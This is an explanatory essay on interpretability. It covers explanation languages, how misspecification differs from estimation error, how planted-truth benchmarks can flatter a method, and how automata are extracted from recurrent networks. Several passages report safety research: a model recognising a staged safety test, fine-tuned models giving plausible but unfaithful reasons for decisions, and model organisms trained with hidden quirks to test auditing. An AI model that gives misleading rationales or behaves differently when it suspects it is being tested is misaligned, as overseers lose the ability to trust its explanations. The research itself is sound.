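# When the explanation language cannot express what the model actually computes

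## What an explanation language is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the field that tries to work out that procedure.

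The network processes an input in stages called layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language model as taking in words and producing words, with only these lists in between. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every activation and weight. The printout is a complete account of the computation, but a human reader can do almost nothing with it.

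Researchers explain a network by replacing it with something simpler, which has to behave like the network in the respects they care about and be small enough to understand. Sometimes they replace parts of the network itself. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, swaps parts of a language model for more readable components and then follows the steps of the resulting "replacement model". More often the replacement is a separate object, such as a short formula. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a general definition of an explanation as a model *g* from a class *G* of models that people can read, such as linear formulas, decision trees or lists of rules.

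A method's explanation language, *G*, is the set of all explanations it can return. The researcher fixes *G* before looking at the network, so the method will return some member of *G* whatever the network does.

### Five kinds of output

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and gives an output that depends on its current state. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted one from a recurrent network, a type that reads its input symbol by symbol and carries an activation forward. They trained a network of 100 units to report whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. They then treated each distinct activation as a state, traced which state each symbol led to, and merged states that gave the same outputs for every further input. Two states remained. A 1 switches the automaton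 from one to the other, and a 0 leaves it where it is. This also explains why such networks can stay correct on strings of 10,000 symbols after training on strings of at most ten.

Importance scores are a different kind of explanation language. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and his co-authors, explains one decision at a time. For a text, it deletes words at random, records the classifier's output on each altered copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a weighted sum over a few words. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reproduces LIME's output for a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christian". The line "Posting: 0.15" means that removing the word "Posting" would lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. The word comes from the email header and has nothing to do with religion, so the score shows that the classifier is bad.

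A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) writes the rebuilt activation as a bias plus a weighted sum of directions, with nearly all the weights at zero. Researchers then try to attach a concept to each direction. For a sentence about a pet, the weights might be 5.0 for "animal", 4.7 for "dog", 4.3 for "golden retriever" and zero for everything else (illustrative numbers).

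A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Python code while forcing most of its weights to zero, then looked for the circuit that closes a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit they found has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer produces one signal that marks an opening quote and another whose sign distinguishes double quotes from single. A later layer uses the first signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing quote the model outputs.

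Lastly, the output can be English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a model that turns an activation into text with a model that rebuilds the activation from that text. One NLA, applied to a language model during a staged safety test, produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

These languages differ in what they can express. The two-state machine handles strings of any length, but it cannot represent a quantity like 0.15. A list of word scores cannot represent the order in which steps happen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an SAE can express an interpretation only as a weighted sum over a fixed vocabulary, a restriction that free text does not have. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built on learned features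 may partly reflect the abstractions the researcher chose.

### Questions, admissible answers and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes all of these methods in one notation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to emotion. Similarly, interpretability methods often return explanations for networks with random weights. In the paper's framework, a researcher makes three choices.

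The first is a distribution $\mu$ over questions about the network. A question can be about plain behaviour, such as what the output is on a given input, or about an intervention, such as what the output would be if someone forced a certain component to the value 1. Then comes $\mathcal{E}$, the set of admissible explanations, which is the explanation language. Finally $D$ measures how far an explanation's answer lies from the network's actual answer. Write $\mathfrak{C}$ for the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ yields. If the questions form a list and $\mu(q)$ is the probability of drawing question $q$ from it, the expected error of $e$ is

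$$L_\mu(e) = \sum_{q} \mu(q) \, D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\bigr).$$

This quantity is the average gap between the network's answer and the explanation's answer to the same question, over many questions drawn at random.

The framework's own table covers importance scores and circuits. The other three kinds of output fit the same mould.

| Output | Admissible explanations ($\mathcal{E}$) | Questions ($\mu$) | Error ($D$) |
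|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | all finite automata | What is the output on this string? | disagreement with the network |
| Importance scores | one score per input feature, added up | What is the output near this input? | gap between the network's output and the sum |
| Feature directions | sums of a few dictionary directions | What is the activation here? | squared distance to the rebuilt activation |
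| Circuit | subgraphs of the network | What is the output with everything else switched off? | difference between output distributions |
| English text | all texts the first model can write | What is the activation here? | squared distance to the rebuilt activation |

The residual error is the smallest expected error that any explanation in the language achieves, $\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e)$. An actual method works from limited data and returns some explanation $\hat{e}$, which may not be the best one available. Its error therefore has two parts:

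$$L_\mu(\hat{e}) = \underbrace{\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e)}_{\text{residual error}} + \underbrace{\left(L_\mu(\hat{e}) - \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e)\right)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

More data and a better search shrink the second part but not the first, which changes only when somebody changes the language, the questions or the measure of error. Researchers can normally estimate only the total, and a large total could come from either part.

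*The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a toy network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Each candidate explanation is a circuit that keeps some of the components and sets the others to zero. A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0.

If we only ask what the network outputs on an ordinary input, the circuit containing just $A$, the circuit containing just $B$, and the circuit containing both all give that output with zero residual error.

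We can add four more questions by asking what happens if someone forces $A$ to 0, $A$ to 1, $B$ to 0, or $B$ to 1. The circuit with both components still makes no mistakes, but the circuit with only $A$ can fail on two of them. If $A$ is forced to 0, the real network still passes $X$ through $B$, while the circuit outputs 0, which is wrong when $X$ is 1. If $B$ is forced to 1, the real network always outputs 1, while the circuit still outputs $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. Each input therefore produces exactly one mistake across the five questions, so if the questions are equally likely, the expected error is exactly one fifth, however often each input occurs. By symmetry, the same holds for $B$ alone.

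A method that could only return circuits of at most one component would have a residual error of one fifth. No amount of testing would reduce this error, because the correct explanation has two components and the language allows at most one.

### Four ways to go wrong

The framework separates four kinds of failure that people tend to lump together as "fragility".

Estimation error is the most familiar kind of error. LIME fits its scores to randomly sampled variants of the input, so a different sample can give different scores. Ribeiro and his co-authors considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too large to overlook. Either way, the remedy is to use ordinary statistical methods, starting with more samples.

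Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly, leaving a high residual error. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". For images, LIME's language consists of scores for patches, each either present or greyed out. No list of such patches can express sepia tone, because the tone belongs to the whole picture, but LIME still returns a weighted list of patches. As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how well the explanation fits the sampled variants, showing the user that estimate, and perhaps using it to choose between languages.

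Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The three-way tie in the toy network is an example. Richer questions broke the tie, but asking for the smallest circuit does not, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are the same size.

The remaining failure is to claim something other than what was measured. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. *The Dead Salmons* reports probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. The probe accounted for about 45% of the variance when fit to the raw word representations, before any layer had processed them. Much of the information was already in those representations, so a successful probe at a later layer is weak evidence that the network computes location.

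This report is about misspecification, but *The Dead Salmons* considers non-identifiability, where several explanations tie for best, the deeper problem. Fixing one can worsen the other. A wider language can reduce residual error, but it also admits more explanations that might tie. Narrowing the language to remove the ties risks excluding the true explanation.

### Faithful and plausible

Bad explanations are more worrying because they can look good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that readers easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

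Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that a faithful explanation can fail a test of whether it highlights the object in a picture. They used a classifier of handwritten digits that only adds up weighted pixels, so each pixel's contribution is an exact explanation by construction. These explanations scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. Wang and Wang then changed the weight on the top-left corner pixel so that it raised every digit's score by the same amount. The classifier's decisions and its 79.51% accuracy stayed the same, but the largest contribution now always came from the corner, so the Pointing Game result fell to 0% even though the explanations were still exact. An edge detector would do well on the same test without using any information about the classifier.

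Text explanations have the same problem. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule and to add a short reason. In their illustration, the rule depends on low oversight, disabled logging and a high estimated risk. Some models learned to cite those facts, while others learned to give a reason that reads just as well but cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score, none of which affects the decision.

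In the notation above, faithfulness means low expected error on a stated set of questions, and plausibility is not part of the formula. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in stressing that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Perfect faithfulness is usually out of reach because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observed, it often requires a complete description of the model, which nobody can read.

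### Why researchers plant answers

An explanation of a real model can't be checked against the correct one, because nobody knows what that is. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that validating a procedure for judging circuits requires testing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits of the models people care about. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same point about the "true features" inside a language model.

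A planted test gets round this by putting the answer in first. It is a test on a model or dataset that researchers build so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They can plant the answer in several places:

- In artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations by adding up directions from a list of 16,384 that they chose themselves, and then check which of those directions an SAE recovers.
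- In real data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looks for groups of personas whose answers depart from the sum of their separate traits. It starts from the answers of three language models, rebuilds them from group averages, and shifts a few chosen groups by a known amount. With nothing planted, every detection is a false alarm.
- In a network's construction. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program directly into a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *InterpBench* supplies transformers that contain a known circuit but have weights resembling those of naturally trained ones.
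- In a network's training. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 language models on randomly drawn decision trees, each using between one and four of ten input fields, and kept only models that matched their tree more than 95% of the time.

An explanation can be correct about the data or about the model, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the two. Faithfulness means being correct about the model. For the newsgroup classifier, an explanation that names "Posting" is faithful because the classifier uses that word, even though the word isn't what makes a text atheist.

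Even then, the planted answer may not describe how the model computes its decisions. Zhong and colleagues know which fields and thresholds determine the decisions because they planted them, but they do not claim that their models store the rule as a decision tree. A network can reproduce a tree's decisions in another way. Researchers who plant an answer also have to write it in some form, such as a tree, a circuit or a sum of directions, and one of the competing methods may return its explanations in that same form.

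## How a limited language fails, and how a planted test can hide it

Suppose a network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs their product. Each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. An additive explanation gives each input a score and adds the scores up, so here it must have the form $a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. (An input with two possible values can contribute only two different amounts, and a constant plus a multiple of the input covers every such pair.) The average squared error over the four possible inputs works out to

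$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_1x_2 - a - b_1x_1 - b_2x_2)^2\right] = 1 + a^2 + b_1^2 + b_2^2,$$

because all the cross terms average to zero. Any score other than zero makes the fit worse. The best additive explanation therefore predicts zero for every input. Its error of 1 equals the variance of the product, so it explains none of the variance. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves the general fact behind this: on random ±1 inputs, the products of different subsets of the inputs are orthonormal, so no weighted sum of some of them can imitate another one even slightly.

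Suppose someone tests the explanation only on inputs where $x_2$ is +1. The product then equals $x_1$, so the additive explanation with $b_1 = 1$ and everything else at zero matches it exactly. On inputs where $x_2$ is −1, the same explanation always gives the wrong sign.

Other cases fall between these extremes. For example, if $x_2$ is +1 in 95% of the test inputs, the best additive fit is $0.9x_1$. It explains 81% of the variance and has the right sign 95% of the time, which many researchers would consider a good result. But it gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though flipping $x_2$ reverses the output on every input.

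### Longer inputs

Mathematicians call the product of $n$ such inputs their parity. It is +1 when an even number of the inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. The best additive fit is still zero. Adding interaction terms, such as a score for each pair or triple of inputs, doesn't help until they include the product of all $n$ inputs. With 20 inputs, a fit using all the other products (1,048,575 terms, counting the constant) would still explain none of the variation in parity.

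A decision tree checks one input bit at each branching point and gives its answer at the leaf where the path ends. *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm* (2013) uses parity as an example of a simple function that needs a full tree, with depth $n$ and therefore $2^n$ leaves. If a path ends before checking every bit, flipping an unchecked bit changes the parity but not the tree's answer, so the tree is right on exactly half of the inputs that follow that path. Small trees are therefore hardly better than guessing. For 20 bits, the full tree has 1,048,576 leaves, and a tree with 1,000 leaves can be right on at most about 50.05% of inputs.

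A finite automaton needs two states for any $n$. It reads the inputs in order and switches state at every −1, like the machine that van Rossem and Saxe extracted from their network.

The tree does badly only because each of its branching points tests a single input. The 2013 paper also describes parity decision trees, whose branching points can test the parity of any group of inputs. Here, such a tree needs only one branching point and two leaves.

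| Language | 2 inputs | 20 inputs | Strings of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per input | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Decision tree | 4 leaves | 1,048,576 leaves | no finite tree |
| Parity decision tree | 2 leaves | 2 leaves | a different question for each length |
| Finite automaton | 2 states | 2 states | 2 states |

### Three outcomes when the truth is out of reach

Sometimes the mismatch shows up as error. Testing the additive explanation of the product on all four inputs shows that it predicts nothing. The scores may look more encouraging, because a method that fits only 25 random inputs will typically return scores of around 0.2 in size from chance correlations in the sample. With more data, the scores shrink towards zero and the error settles at 1.

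In other cases the explanation keeps growing. A method that fits decision trees can reduce its error on parity to zero if the number of leaves is unlimited, but each extra input doubles the number of leaves needed. Someone looking at a tree with a million leaves could easily conclude that the network does something very complicated.

The worst outcome is a wrong explanation that scores well because the test inputs are too narrow, as when $x_2$ is nearly always +1. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences, then simplified the part of the second layer that determines which earlier brackets influence the prediction, keeping only four directions of the relevant activations. On bracket patterns from training, the simplified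 model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

When Friedman and colleagues instead forced each position to draw on a single earlier position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original, rather than worse, on sequences with deeper nesting. With either simplification, someone who studied the simplified model would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The four directions came from a sample of 1,000 training sequences, so a different four might have worked better on new patterns. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the language was too small or the directions were poorly chosen, and neither problem could be detected from the near-perfect score.

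They saw similar gaps in larger models trained on computer code. The gaps seemed widest on predictions that require the model to use one particular feature in a precise, context-dependent way. The product is an extreme case, since the meaning of $x_1$ depends entirely on $x_2$. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, concludes that an explanation should predict when a model will generalise and when it will fail. Checking an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding.

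### Can't a large enough explanation express anything?

A decision tree with enough leaves can reproduce any function of $n$ two-valued inputs, and so can a sum with enough interaction terms. One could therefore object that most explanation languages aren't really limited, and that parity is just awkward to write down in them.

The objection does not distinguish between two kinds of limit. Some truths can't be stated in a given language at any length. An additive explanation of 20 inputs has only 20 scores and a constant, so it can't be extended. Adding interaction terms means switching to another language, which may be sensible but doesn't help readers of the original 20 scores. Other truths can be stated, but only at a length that grows with the number of inputs. For example, a decision tree can compute parity exactly for any fixed number of inputs $n$, but no finite tree can do so for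 strings of unlimited length.

In practice the second limit often turns into the first, because an explanation has to be short enough for people to read. A tree limited to 1,000 leaves cannot express the parity of 20 inputs, just as a sum cannot.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. This is close to true by definition, since a shorter program with no errors would itself have been the shortest program. The theorem might seem to make the choice of explanation language unimportant, because every simpler explanation is wrong somewhere, whichever language it is in.

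A program can compute parity in a couple of lines for any number of inputs, so the theorem allows an explanation of parity that is both short and perfect. The million leaves result from choosing decision trees as the explanation language.

### Three ways to plant an answer

How much a planted test can show depends on where the researcher puts the answer. The easiest place is in the data, where the researcher labels random inputs with a chosen rule and trains a network on them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists computing labels from random features without noise as a typical method. But the network may not use the rule that produced the labels.

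Careful design can make this less likely. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests heat maps of the image regions behind a classifier's decision. Its test images are crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes with circles, squares and triangles pasted on in random colours, sizes, angles and positions. A classifier might partly rely on the sky or the branches to recognise a bird in a photograph, but the background in these scenes should not help it identify the shape. Even so, the paper calls it a reasonable assumption that the regions the classifier relies on match the planted shape.

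Writing the answer into the weights removes the assumption. For example, the product of two ±1 inputs equals $|x_1 + x_2| - 1$, which a network with two hidden units can compute exactly, but it also equals $1 - |x_1 - x_2|$. A network built on the first formula adds its inputs and one built on the second subtracts them, yet the two agree on all four possible input pairs. (They differ on other inputs. If both inputs are 0, the first outputs −1 and the second outputs 1.) A researcher who plants the product in the data doesn't know which of these networks training will produce, or whether it will produce either.

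*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that many different models can fit the same data, so an answer derived from the data is trustworthy only if the researcher also builds the model. It therefore pairs its artificial datasets with handmade models. Researchers can build transformers for the same purpose with tools such as Tracr. But a handmade network may look very different from a trained one.

The third option is to train the answer into an existing language model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Safety researchers call the result a model organism. It might be trained on false facts about baking cakes, or trained not to reveal a secret word. Researchers then test whether an interpretability method can uncover what the model was trained to do.

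Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the subject of a model's fine-tuning can be far too easy to detect. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated web text, averaged the difference between their activations over the first few words, and translated that difference into words. For one model with false beliefs about cakes, the top results included "Culinary". An AI agent given such results, along with text the model wrote with the difference added to its activations, identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

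Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can fit them better by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else. Broad training of the kind that produces a chatbot left little or no trace, so a method that does well by detecting these traces may have nothing to detect in an ordinary model.

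The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the behaviour into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms with seven training recipes and three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They tuned the recipes so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often. One method they tested, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the correct quirk 41.1% of the time on average. They also trained fresh models on transcripts written by the quirky models (distillation). The new models showed the quirk about as often as the old ones, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%.

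The recipe that made a quirk easiest to find often changed with the quirk or the base model. Szablewski and colleagues also cast doubt on a proposed remedy. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues with equal amounts of related and unrelated data, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Their models had only about a billion weights each, so larger ones may behave differently. Even so, a score on one model organism is weak evidence about the score on another.

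### Why a planted test can flatter

Even if the network uses exactly the planted rule, a planted test can hide the limits of a method's language. If every planted truth lies inside that language, the residual error is zero in every trial, and the score measures only the estimation error, which depends on how well the method searches. For example, a method that fits additive explanations will do very well on a benchmark of additive functions, but that benchmark can't test how the method handles products because it contains none.

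People who work on inverse problems have a name for this. An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from its measured effects, such as the position of a mirror from the light it reflects. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, explains that the "crime" is to generate artificial data with some model and then use the same model to analyse them. His simplest example of a mismatch generates a measurement from an unknown quantity $\varphi$ with the quadratic formula $a_0 + a_1\varphi + a_2\varphi^2$, and then tries to recover $\varphi$ with a linear formula that lacks the last term. The estimate comes out as

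$$\varepsilon = \varphi + \frac{a_2}{a_1}\varphi^2,$$

so the relative error is $|a_2\varphi/a_1|$. If $a_2/a_1$ is 0.5 and $\varphi$ is 0.8, the estimate is 40% too high, without any noise in the data. Had the researcher generated the data with the linear formula as well, the error would have been zero.

Wirgin partly defends the inverse crime. When the formula that generates the data and the formula fitted to it are both quadratic, the equation usually has a second solution, which is wrong but fits the data just as well. A matched test can therefore expose non-identifiability. He also argues that anyone who wants accurate answers should avoid a mismatch. This is true but not much use to someone studying a trained network, because nobody knows the formula that generated the data.

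The researcher's choice of unit for the correct answer can also favour a method. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* includes a test on tables of numbers. It defines a feature's importance as the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one level on a 100-level scale. Apart from a scaling factor, this is roughly the slope of the output, which is what the gradient method computes. The gradient method scored 0.980 out of 1 for similarity to the correct answer, while the other five scored between 0.560 and 0.784, with LIME last.

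The same paper also tests methods on silhouettes of birds, where importance means how much the output changes when a whole part, such as a wing, is removed. The gradient method's similarity score was only 0.378 on these images. On a second measure, which checks whether relevant pixels get higher scores than random ones, it got 0.500, no better than chance. LIME came first on that measure with 0.932, helped by its patches, which separate the bird from the background. The two tests also use different networks and data, so the change of unit may not explain the whole reversal.

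*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the extreme case, in which any explanation method ranks first if the metric is closeness to that method's own output. It also gives a less contrived example. Occlusion scores each word by how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted, and one existing metric checks whether a method's scores rank the words by the size of those same changes, so occlusion always gets a perfect score. Zhou and Shah don't conclude that such metrics are worthless. They searched directly for the explanations that scored best on one pair of popular metrics, and these also did well on several others.

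A planted test can also hide a language's limits if the planted truth is too small. A method limited to 16 leaves recovers the parity of four inputs exactly, so it would score perfectly on a benchmark that stops at four inputs. But it can't be right more than about 51% of the time on the parity of ten inputs.

Test inputs can hide a failure even when the researcher knows every detail of the system. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested methods that compare artificial networks with brain recordings by replacing the recordings with the activity of known networks. The methods did not reliably identify the right network, and their success depended partly on the images shown. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used an AI-guided search to write programs that predict the activity of the 36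 neural units in a simulated zebrafish that responds to moving stripes. The best program beat every standard forecasting method on the three patterns of motion in the training data, but it failed on a fourth pattern, and its internal connections didn't match those of the simulated fish.

When Lueckmann and colleagues gave the search a wiring diagram showing which connections exist, it found programs that handled the new pattern and recovered the connection strengths. This is encouraging, but the diagram came from the simulation itself, so the narrower language was certain to include the true circuit. With a real fish, success would depend on having the right diagram. Lueckmann and colleagues also found that the true circuit, run without its visual input, predicted the activity less accurately than a simple average did. A researcher who left out the visual input and ranked explanations by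 their error would have rejected the correct one.

Simulated data can accidentally reveal the answer. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$, and a researcher simulates this by setting $Y$ equal to $X$ plus independent noise. If $X$ and the noise each have a variance of 1, $Y$ has a variance of 2, so an algorithm can identify the cause just by picking the variable with the lower variance. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that this pattern could explain the success of some algorithms that infer causes from data. A simple baseline that sorts variables by variance performed as well as those algorithms. When the researchers rescaled all the variables to have the same variance, the algorithms failed.

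Finally, researchers choose which planted tests to run and which to report. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a statistical method that they expected to have no advantage, and it showed none in a test they had specified in advance. They then changed how they generated the data, dropped the closest competitor from the comparison and reported only the favourable conditions, which made the method look better than well-established ones. They recommend publishing a simulation's plan before running it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its own framework can't stop anyone from choosing a task on which a favoured explanation will do best, and asks researchers at least to report the choice.

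### A ranking that reverses

A small calculation shows how much the mix of planted truths can matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Method A scores 0.98 on truths inside its language and 0.30 on truths outside it. Method B uses a broader language and searches it less well, so it scores 0.90 and 0.85 on the same two groups. If a share $p$ of the planted truths lies inside A's language, A has the higher average when

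$$0.98p + 0.30(1-p) > 0.90p + 0.85(1-p),$$

which simplifies to $p > 0.55/0.63 \approx 0.873$. A leads only if more than about 87% of the planted truths lie inside its language.

| Share inside A's language | A (invented) | B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.88 |

A gains 0.08 on each truth its language can express and loses 0.55 on each one it can't, so it needs about seven gains to offset one loss. A will win on any benchmark that plants only truths its language can express. Whether A is the better choice for a real network depends on what share of that network's computations fit A's language, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

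### What a fail and a pass each show

If a method fails a matched test and the network really uses the planted rule, the cause must be a poor search, too little data, a bug or a tie between several explanations, because the residual error is zero by construction. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to producing images of the inside of the body from electrical measurements at its surface, recommends a matched test without noise as a first check on the program. For the next stage, it recommends generating the data with an independent model, or at the very least on a much finer grid that the reconstruction program has no access to.

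Passing a matched test shows that the method can find a rule of that form, at that size, on those inputs. The test is useful because a method that can't find an additive rule in an additive network is unlikely to be useful anywhere. But a pass is not evidence about the residual error on a network whose computation may have a different form.

Tests can also use systems that people understand but that nobody designed with the methods in mind. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular methods for analysing brain data to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level.

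A method whose language cannot express the truth will always get something wrong, but its user may not be able to tell. For the product, a report with scores of zero and 0% of the variance explained is an obvious failure, but a report with a score of 0.9 for $x_1$, zero for $x_2$ and 81% of the variance explained looks like a success.

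## Rules and finite automata

Van Rossem and Saxe's two-state parity machine belongs to a line of research that began around 1990. Describing a recurrent network as an automaton is difficult because an automaton has a fixed number of states, while the network's state vector, the list of numbers it carries from symbol to symbol, can vary continuously.

Researchers run the network on many strings, divide the space of possible state vectors into regions, and treat each region as a single state. Then they record which region the network moves to next for each combination of region and input symbol. A region counts as accepting if the network accepts strings that end there.

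The methods differ mainly in how they draw the regions. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles split the range of each number in the vector into equal intervals, as described in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018). Even with two intervals per number, a vector of 50 numbers has $2^{50}$ regions, over a quadrillion. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method on their own networks, it often produced more than 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds without finishing. Other researchers use a clustering algorithm to group nearby vectors into a preset number of clusters.

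### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) argued that extraction methods can return an automaton even when the network doesn't work like one. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible continuation. Extraction methods instead group state vectors that are close together, and in some systems closeness is a poor predictor of future outputs.

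One of his examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If we cut the range into eight equal regions, doubling stretches the first region, from 0 to 1/8, over the range from 0 to 1/4, which covers two regions. The extracted machine therefore has two possible next states and nothing to determine which one follows, so it looks random even though the rule is deterministic. Cutting the range into 16 or 1,024 equal regions doesn't help, because doubling still stretches each region over two.

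Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three state units, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started the network from 1,000 states within a ball of radius 0.01. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the states had spread over the full range that the network visits. This sensitivity to initial conditions is a defining feature of chaos. Kolen added that it is probably intractable to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with a great many.

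His other argument concerns a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. The record consists of "sentences" such as *rrrlll*, a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with the lengths of the two runs differing by at most one. Kolen pooled the sentences from wheels turning at many speeds, so the runs can be of any length.

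No finite automaton can recognise the pooled language. An automaton with 100 states must return to an earlier state within the first 100 r's, so it cannot distinguish two different numbers of r's. To match the runs, a machine needs a stack, which is a pile of items. It adds an item for each r and removes one for each l. Languages that such a machine can recognise are called context-free.

If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, l, c and r, the sentences become *rrrccclll* and so on, with three runs of nearly equal length. One stack is no longer enough, because matching the c's against the r's uses up the record of how many r's there were. The language is now context-sensitive and requires a still more powerful machine, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen concluded that it is the researcher's bias that makes a network equivalent to a finite automaton.

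The argument is limited because a single wheel produces at most three different sentences with two regions, or seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite list. The jump in complexity appears only when we pool many wheels, but a researcher usually studies one trained network. The chaotic network shows that such networks can exist, but not how often training produces them.

Kolen also conceded that extraction can be useful engineering. Someone who only wants a working automaton can train a network, extract the automaton and discard the network, so the network's real dynamics don't matter. But he pointed out that tractable algorithms for learning such automata already existed, citing one Dana Angluin published in 1987.

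### The network as teacher

Angluin's algorithm, $L^*$, learns an automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question: whether a particular string belongs to the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

One example is the language of all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The first steps follow a similar example in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026). The learner finds that the empty string belongs to the language and 0 does not, so these two strings must lead to different states. The string 1 doesn't belong either, so the learner provisionally gives it the same state as 0.

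The resulting two-state automaton wrongly rejects 11, and the teacher returns that string. The learner now compares what happens when it adds a 1 to each string: 11 belongs to the language but 01 doesn't, so 1 and 0 need separate states. The new three-state automaton wrongly accepts 010. Adding a 0 then separates 0 from 01, which gives a fourth state. The learner's table now looks like this:

| String so far | Add nothing | Add 1 | Add 0 |
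|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| 0 | reject | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject |
| 01 | reject | reject | reject |

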